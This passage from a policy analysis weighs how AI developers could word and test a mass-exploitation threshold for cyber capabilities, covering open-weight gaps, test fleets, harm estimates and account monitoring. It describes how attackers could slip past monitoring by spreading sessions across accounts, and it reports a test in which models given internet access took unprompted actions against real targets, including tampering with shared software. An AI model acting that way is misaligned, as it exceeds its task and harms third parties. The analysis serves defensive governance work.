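A threshold for soft targets might instead apply to so many models that restricting any one of them would change little, because criminals who cannot get a restricted model can wait for a comparable open-weight one. AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

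Price makes this objection stronger for soft targets. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Someone attacking thousands of easy targets would prefer the cheaper model even if both were freely available. Restricting the expensive model would matter mainly for targets the cheaper one could not handle.

Whether open-weight models already meet a soft-target threshold depends on how demanding the threshold is. They can solve some hacking tasks cheaply, but GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested at the time, stalled about a third of the way through AISI's undefended company network. That result fell well short of a threshold requiring the complete takeover of many such networks.

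This may already have changed, because open-weight models would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026 if the gap of 4 to 7 months held. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump in ability.

A delay of a few months still has some value. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Restricting a closed model is useful during that period if defenders use the time to prepare, and much less useful once an equally capable open-weight model is available.

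An early threshold makes more sense for developers of open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that these developers should set more cautious triggers because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model after release. One person can remove the model's safeguards and share the modified copy with everyone. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, so the demand for more caution does not come only from competitors who keep their models closed.

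Tse and colleagues also think the largest open-weight models are dangerous mainly in the hands of well-resourced attackers, because running and modifying them takes substantial computing power and expertise. This weakens the claim that anyone can use them. An amateur could pay a hosting company to run one, but the company might notice the attacks.

How much a new model adds also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's criterion for new harm compares frontier AI with the tools available in about 2021. Anthropic's jailbreak scale uses the tools available at the time of assessment, so the baseline rises whenever another developer releases a better model.

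With a moving baseline, many small increases can add up without any of them looking serious. This argument, too, is a reconstruction. Suppose existing tools allow 5,000 break-ins a year, and five developers, one after another, release models that each raise the number by 20%. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution modest, but the total reaches about 12,400. Measured against a fixed baseline of the original tools, the increase is almost 150%.

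A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a danger deserves a threshold. To decide whether restricting a particular model would prevent attacks, a developer also needs to know what attackers could use instead. Otherwise, it might impose burdensome restrictions that prevent no attacks.

### The case for hardness

OpenAI stresses novel attacks in its Critical threshold because they are unpredictable and scarce. Two further reasons to focus on hardened targets are that the most dangerous systems tend to be the best protected and that a rare feat makes it easier to tell models apart. Together, these reasons make a reasonable case, although OpenAI does not present it in this form.

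Defenders cannot patch a flaw they do not know about, and security tools that recognise known attacks may miss a new one. For a well-run organisation, that makes new attacks much more worrying than old ones. The difference matters less to an organisation that does not install patches and has no working defence against either kind of attack.

Novelty also doesn't reliably predict how much damage an exploit will do. WannaCry caused widespread damage using a flaw that had already been patched. The stronger part of OpenAI's reasoning is scarcity. If very few people can produce an exploit for a hardened system, a model that produces one on demand adds a great deal to what attackers can do.

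The claim that the most dangerous systems are hardened is only partly true. OpenAI worries about attacks on military and industrial systems, and on its own infrastructure. The operators of military networks and AI laboratories have strong reasons to protect them, but industrial equipment often gets less care. Some of this equipment is hard to reach from the internet, so an old flaw does not automatically make it easy to attack. Still, a model that could shut down badly maintained water plants would be dangerous even if it could not break into any bank.

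Well-defended organisations also depend on poorly defended ones. If one small firm in 10,000 has a trusted connection to a bank, five of the 50,000 firms in the thought experiment would have one. An intruder at those five firms might not get into a bank, because a careful bank limits what its suppliers can reach. But NotPetya showed that one computer running a supplier's software can lead to the loss of an entire company network.

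Hardened targets are better for comparing the most capable models, because a test that every new model passes cannot show which one has improved. After Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network, AISI concluded that environments without defences would no longer be difficult enough to separate the most capable models. But a developer setting a threshold needs to know whether a model is too dangerous to release without more protection, and a test that no longer ranks the best models may still show that.

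A hardened-target attack is also easier to demonstrate than a mass campaign. Experts could watch Astra break out of a browser on a machine set up for the purpose, but no developer can ethically have its model attack 50,000 real firms. Any estimate of a mass campaign's effects has to rely on a smaller sample or a simulation, and real networks vary more than simulated ones.

The hardness argument is strongest when an attacker can repeat the rare feat. In the thought experiment, an attacker could use the bank model against 100 banks for $50 million, which a state could easily afford. If that stopped payments across several countries, the damage could far exceed the $3 billion lost by the small firms, and the bank model would need the stronger safeguards. The small-firm model would need them more if the bank model's success depended on a peculiarity of one bank and attackers had no substitute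 for the small-firm model.

### New and irreversible harm

OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a danger are that the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI already tracks cyber, so mass exploitation does not have to meet the criteria separately, but they are a useful test of whether a framework should cover it.

Harm is net new if the tools of about 2021 did not allow it at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately, or that nobody has a feasible way to repair it. Different kinds of mass exploitation meet these criteria to different degrees:

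| What the attacker does with the model | Net new? | Instantaneous or irremediable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs one old exploit against thousands of identical systems | No | Depends on what the attacker does next |
| Releases a worm that wipes vulnerable computers | Not for a skilled state, but perhaps for an amateur | Yes |
| Extorts 50,000 different firms over a year, with little skill | Yes, if no such attacker could have done it before | Mostly no |
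| Steals and publishes patients' records from thousands of clinics | Perhaps in its scale or cost | Yes, once the records are public |
| Wipes thousands of different networks on one day, with little skill | Yes | Yes, for data without usable backups |

Attacks that do sudden damage are often of an old kind, such as NotPetya in 2017. A cheap, adaptable attack by someone with little skill is a newer possibility, but it may do its damage gradually. Mass exploitation best meets both criteria, sudden damage and novelty, when an unskilled attacker can damage many different networks at almost the same time.

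The year-long extortion campaign is harder to classify than the table suggests. Each firm suffers its loss immediately, so the campaign probably fails the last criterion only if "the outcome" means the total loss across all firms. Stolen medical records are different because later security improvements cannot make them private again.

All five cases must still meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and most would cause far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also asks for evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm, but existing tests rarely measure how an attack would perform across thousands of different networks. These difficulties are a much stronger objection to treating every form of mass exploitation as catastrophic than to a threshold limited to fast, destructive campaigns by people who could not have run them before.

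### Security testing and unpatched systems

Safeguards against mass exploitation could hinder people who protect computer systems. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own networks, use the same public exploits and password attacks that criminals use against poorly defended systems. Restricting a model's help with these methods might affect more everyday security work than restricting its ability to find new flaws in a browser.

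Developers already accept some burden on security testers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic intends them to block penetration testing, password attacks and exploit development until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users. Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits partly because attackers can build them from public reports or patches. Blocking it protects poorly defended systems as well as hardened ones, so a mass-exploitation threshold might add little to the burden on testers who use Fable 5.

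OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. The system may pause or stop legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get refusals for a wider range of requests. A tester with a new account and no public record could struggle to prove that their work is legitimate.

Telling defenders from attackers is hard when they make the same request. Kapoor and colleagues noted this problem for vulnerability detection, which is often legitimate. Scale might help a little, because a tester usually has permission to attack a particular set of systems, while a mass exploiter attacks systems belonging to thousands of unrelated owners. A developer could look for that pattern, but attackers could divide the work among many accounts, and a large security company may have thousands of clients.

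Some safeguards would burden defenders less. Anthropic prohibits help with ransomware, destructive programs and self-spreading malware because it thinks these are much more useful to attackers than to defenders. Such restrictions target the most damaging part of a campaign. They would not stop a thief who only wants to copy files, but Anthropic separately prohibits help with taking stolen data out of a victim's systems.

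Another objection is that the owners of unpatched systems should patch them. Patching would work against every attacker, including those who use open-weight models or no AI. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organisations to apply security updates regularly, control access and keep proper logs. If all 50,000 firms in the thought experiment did this well, the second model would have few victims.

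But most of them won't do it soon. On 21 October 2026, the day the PHP project released its emergency patches, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for government help to strengthen cyber defences. OpenAI acknowledged that insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance had persisted for decades. It described the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give defenders an advantage before advanced attack capabilities became widespread.

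Some owners also have no patch to install, such as those who run old versions of PHP. The people harmed may have no control over the system. A patient cannot update a hospital's server, and an employee cannot choose a payroll company's software. An owner may be to blame for leaving a system vulnerable, but an AI developer still has to consider what attackers will do with its model while it remains so.

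Patching and safeguards can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Restricting a closed model may give system owners a few more months to patch, and the patches will keep working after an equally capable open-weight model appears. If such a model is already available, spending money on fixing old systems will probably prevent more break-ins than restricting the closed model further.

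## How a mass-exploitation threshold could be worded and tested

A developer could tie a mass-exploitation threshold to a feat, a rate of break-ins or an amount of expected harm, or could split it into two tiers. A threshold based on a feat is the easiest to test today, and Claude Mythos Preview would probably have met one in April 2026. A rate is closer to what makes mass exploitation dangerous, but measuring it would require a large simulated fleet of systems, which nobody appears to have built. The draft wordings in this section are illustrations, not any developer's policy.

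### A feat

> The model can carry out complete attacks on organisations with limited security, from finding a way in to taking control, without human help.

This wording is close to the autonomy level that Google DeepMind set in 2024 and later dropped. A tester would first have to define two terms. "Limited security" could mean that patches are at least 30 days late, logins need no second factor and nobody watches the network. "Can" could mean succeeding in one attempt out of ten or nine out of ten. The tester could then build 20 simulated small companies and start the model outside their networks.

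GPT-4 would almost certainly have failed this test in 2024. It exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when researchers gave it descriptions of them, but each was on a single prepared system, and taking over a company's network requires many more steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4o, a newer model, solved only 12.5% of the exercises in the Cybench hacking benchmark in May 2024. AISI, quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, judged that the best models of that time could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Nobody appears to have tested GPT-4 on a whole company network, so its failure is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

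Claude Mythos Preview would probably have met a version of the threshold that required only occasional success in April 2026. According to the newsletter Agentic AI, Anthropic concluded that the model could carry out whole attacks by itself, at least against small companies with weak security. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, which began inside the network, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 65%, so it is unclear whether it would have met a version that required success most of the time.

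GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly have met the threshold in September 2026. OpenAI's main evidence at the time came from a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A model that can find and combine new flaws in those should easily be able to exploit old flaws in a small firm's systems, but taking over a network also requires other skills, such as stealing passwords. AISI provided direct evidence of those skills in December, when it reported that Astra had completed all 11 of its working runs against a simulated network with fairly strong security.

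The main weakness of a threshold defined by a feat is that it leaves out cost and quantity. A model that spent a week and $20,000 attacking each small firm would meet the threshold, although few criminals would pay that much. A model that did almost all the work for $2 per firm but needed a person to approve one step would not meet it, even though one person could approve hundreds of attacks a day.

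### A rate of break-ins

> Without human help or a list of targets, the model compromises at least 50 different, unfamiliar systems per day and at least 10 per $1,000 spent, counting only systems that existing tools miss. Its cost per system is at most a fifth of a skilled human team's.

The daily figure reflects how many systems an attacker can reach before their owners patch them, and the figure per $1,000 reflects which victims are worth attacking. The word "unfamiliar" excludes scripts that run one exploit against thousands of identical machines.

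*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that the main danger of frontier AI in cyber is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. It suggests comparing a model's speed with that of people and non-AI tools, and measuring whether the model can repeat a task across several targets. In the paper's test, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges. The paper concludes that AI at the time mostly made attackers faster and let them do more, without giving them major new abilities.

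The comparison with existing tools needs care. Suppose a tester tries three ways of attacking the same simulated fleet:

| Attacker | Systems compromised | Cost and time | Systems the scanner missed | Missed systems per $1,000 | Missed systems per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner with public exploits | 40 | $100, one day | – | – | – |
| Three skilled people with the same tools | 85 | $9,000, five days | 45 | 5 | 9 |
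| The model with the same tools | 160 | $4,000, one day | 120 | 30 | 120 |

The scanner compromises 400 systems per $1,000, ten times as many as the model, because it compromises only the easiest ones. Comparing total rates would therefore make the model look almost useless. On the systems the scanner misses, the model costs one-sixth as much as the human team and is about 13 times as fast, so it meets the draft threshold.

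The daily figure means little unless the tester limits how many copies of the model run at once, since an attacker with more money can run more copies. The human baseline also has to be the same for every developer. Aguirre, van Soest and Sperisen, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recommend standard uplift benchmarks for the tasks that hold attackers back most.

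Choosing the minimum rate is harder than measuring it, because the right number depends on how many criminals would use the model. At $60,000 per firm, $1 billion in losses over a year takes about 16,700 victims, or 46 a day. A single attacker would need that rate, but 50 attackers with the same model would each need fewer than one victim a day.

The main problem with a rate is that it measures break-ins rather than damage. The attacker who used PHP2Shell against firewalls compromised 24 of them but went further into only two networks. A tester could partly correct for this by counting a system only if the model also reaches something valuable, such as the firm's backups or customer database.

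### Testing a fleet of unlike systems

To measure a rate, a tester could scatter 400 simulated organisations across a private block of 65,536 internet addresses, most of them unused. The model would get the block, a budget and a deadline. It would have to scan the addresses and choose its own targets, as a real mass exploiter does.

Three hundred of the organisations would have a weakness, such as a known flaw, a common password or an exposed management page. The builders would vary the software, versions, settings and network layouts so that an exploit for one organisation would usually need changes to work on another. The known flaws should have become public after the model's training data ended, because the Frontier Model Forum warns that models sometimes solve challenges whose solutions were in their training data. Real attackers can read about new flaws, so the model should have an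 offline copy of the CVE catalogue and any public exploits.

Another 60 organisations would be fully patched, though some would report an old version number, as some real web hosts do. The last 40 would be decoys. If the model attacked a decoy, the test would block its internet address for several hours, as real defenders might. A few of the vulnerable organisations would have monitoring that could shut an intruder out, but most would have none, because poorly defended organisations rarely do. A system that crashed during an attack would stay down, so the model could not keep retrying until an attack worked.

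Each organisation would hold a random secret that only an administrator could read. A program would check the secrets and count each organisation once. This would make it harder for a model to get credit for a false claim or extra credit for breaking into the same organisation repeatedly.

A fleet of this size would also give more precise results. If the model got into 40% of the 300 vulnerable organisations, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, compared with about 30 for a test of ten attempts. The true margin would be somewhat wider, because simulated organisations from the same builder tend to share quirks.

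The fleet must have no connection to the real internet. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which AISI deliberately gave models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets without being told to. Claude Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious was an attempt to tamper with open-source software that other people use.

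Existing tests lack several of these features. AISI plans tests with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, according to The Decoder, but these would mainly improve the evidence about hardened targets. The larger gaps for mass exploitation are that the model doesn't have to find its victims among thousands of addresses, and that testers don't report how many different organisations it can break into per dollar.

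The result would still depend heavily on the mix of systems tested. A developer could lower its model's score by including fewer easy targets, so an outside body should use records of real break-ins to set the mix before the test.

### Expected harm

> All the model's users together are expected to cause at least $1 billion more damage within a year than they would without it.

To apply this threshold, a developer would calculate the following with and without the model, then subtract:

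attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × loss per success

Suppose that without the model, 500 attackers make 200 attempts each, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $60,000. Victims lose $120 million in total. With the model, 600 attackers make 1,000 attempts each and 3% of attempts succeed, so losses rise to $1.08 billion. The model adds $960 million, just under the threshold. If the success rate with the model were 3.5%, it would add $1.14 billion and meet the threshold.

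Nobody can estimate a success rate that precisely, and the errors multiply. If each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of four when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 16 when all four numbers are too high or all are too low.

The most detailed published attempt comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Murray and colleagues built nine models of AI-assisted attacks, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. In the model closest to mass exploitation, moderately capable criminals use flaws in internet-facing software to extort ransoms from small firms.

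The researchers first estimated each number for a world without useful AI, mostly from records of past attacks. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave 50 estimates for the small-firm scenario, along with ranges of plausible values. A computer drew repeatedly from those ranges to produce a distribution of total losses.

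A few very high estimates pulled the average loss above the middle half of the experts' estimates. A model could therefore meet a threshold based on the average but not one based on the median.

Because expert surveys are slow and expensive, Murray and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate expert estimates, and relied on these for the other eight scenarios. In the small-firm scenario, where they had both kinds of estimate, the human experts' estimates of the increase in losses were much higher than the model's, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

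The simulated experts expected more criminals to attack small firms but little change in the number attacking large ones, which supports the concern about soft targets. However, the number of attempts per attacker was not the main reason for the change in risk in any of the nine scenarios. This fits poorly with the idea that AI is dangerous because it lets each criminal attack far more victims. The simulated experts thought that limited infrastructure and the risk of arrest would limit attackers. The two benchmarks behind the estimates also don't test whether a model can repeat an attack on many targets, so the experts had little evidence on this point.

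Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. SaferAI's summary of the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, adds that the models treat the numbers as independent, assume that defences stay the same and have not been checked against real incidents. A critic replied that attacks would multiply if they became very profitable and that defenders would respond if losses grew, and thought it better to ask experts directly for the total damage. SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier and that separate estimates show where experts disagree.

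Asking experts directly has also produced wide estimates. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed about 20 cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters on worms that destroy or encrypt data. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an exploit as powerful as EternalBlue within three months. Under that assumption, the median expert's forecast of total worm damage in 2026 rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion. Halstead and Righetti found even the $15 billion baseline implausible, because past worms imply only about $1 billion a year. They trusted a separate calculation more, which suggested that AI would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but its 90% ranges were very wide too, with the top 10 to 100 times the bottom.

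This uncertainty is the main problem with a threshold based on expected harm. If a developer's estimate runs from $200 million to $20 billion, a $1 billion threshold lies inside the range, and the developer can argue that the expected harm is above or below it. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose a threshold without numbers because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably.

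It is also hard to decide which ability to test. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a $100 billion attack on the grid would have to cut off around 100 million people for roughly a week. It finds no single technical step that is the main obstacle for attackers, so a developer who accepted the $100 billion figure would still not know what to measure. The choice is easier for worms, because Halstead and Righetti's respondents broadly agreed that writing the exploit was the hardest part.

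Harm estimates may be more useful for designing other thresholds than as thresholds themselves. They can show which abilities matter most and roughly how high to set a rate. Halstead and Righetti recommend that developers count expected costs over about 6 to 12 months when they set capability thresholds. That period would suit a mass-exploitation threshold because other models and defences change quickly.

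### Two tiers

> **Tier 1:** The model breaks into weakly defended organisations at the stated rate.
> **Tier 2:** The model breaks into hardened organisations, or breaks into weakly defended ones at 100 times the Tier 1 rate.

A Tier 1 model would need monitoring for large-scale misuse and limits on automated attacks. A Tier 2 model would also need restricted access and much stronger protection against theft. The developer could use the fleet test for weakly defended targets and have experts lead attacks on hardened ones.

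Without the second half of Tier 2, no amount of damage to soft targets could put a model in the top tier, which is a weakness of some existing frameworks. The 100-fold increase fixes this, but the number is arbitrary. The design's main failure is that choosing the number requires a judgement about how much damage to small firms is as serious as the breach of a hardened target.

Testing the lower tier first could also save work. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the least sophisticated attacks that could cause harm, since a model that fails at those is unlikely to be capable of harmful attacks that demand more skill. If a model could not break into any weakly defended organisation, experts would rarely need to spend weeks testing it on hardened ones.

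Two tiers look like the most practical of the four designs, because a mistake in the lower tier does relatively little harm. If a noisy test puts a harmless model in Tier 1, its users face some extra monitoring, but the developer can still release it. Developers could therefore start with a simple feat as the Tier 1 test and replace it with a rate once someone has built a fleet. The limited consequences of a Tier 1 mistake also weaken the objection that a soft-target threshold would apply too early.

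### Safeguards against high-volume misuse

Mass exploitation gives a developer many chances to notice it. Suppose monitoring catches 1% of malicious sessions. An attacker who needs one session to develop a zero-day has a 99% chance of escaping notice, while one who needs 500 sessions from the same account has less than a 1% chance, if detection is independent across sessions. In practice the second attacker's chance would be higher, because a trick that evades monitoring once will often work again.

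The attacker can also spread the work over 500 accounts. The developer would then catch about five of them, and the other 495 would carry on. To stop the campaign, the developer would have to link the accounts through something they share, such as a payment method, an IP address or very similar instructions.

Blocking individual requests works better against a zero-day, which one blocked request may be enough to stop, than against mass exploitation, where some steps look harmless on their own. Anthropic classes scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk and expects its classifiers to allow many such requests. If an attacker also gets a few password attacks past the classifiers, the developer could still notice that the same account had scanned a million addresses and then tried to log in to machines belonging to hundreds of unrelated owners.

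A developer could also limit how many outside systems an ordinary account can attack, and ask for proof of permission to attack more. Security companies could apply for higher limits through a scheme like Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved defenders access to some restricted uses.

The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The median account used 16 attack techniques. The suspected Chinese state hackers who targeted about 30 organisations in 2025 got the highest possible risk score but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The hackers stood out because they had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. Guru and colleagues say that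 Anthropic is developing ways to detect this. Their study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many similar attackers went unnoticed.

Account monitoring also fails if the attacker uses the model once to write an exploit and then runs it everywhere with an ordinary script. The developer would see only one session, however many victims there were. A single exploit works best when the targets are nearly identical. If they differ, the attacker has to keep returning to the model to adapt the exploit, which gives the developer more chances to notice. AI also adds most to mass exploitation when targets differ, so account monitoring is most useful in those cases.

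None of this works once people can download an open-weight model with the same ability. Its developer can't monitor, limit or recall the copies, and attackers can use them to avoid the safeguards on closed models.

Before that point, developers can still give defenders more time. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents to compare immediate open-weight release with two alternatives: keeping the model closed with safeguards, and giving selected defenders an unrestricted version four months before everyone else. The median estimates were that both would reduce the risk from worms, though respondents disagreed widely about how much. They thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, who are also the most likely to need a model for mass exploitation. Several doubted that four months would be enough for defenders to prepare.
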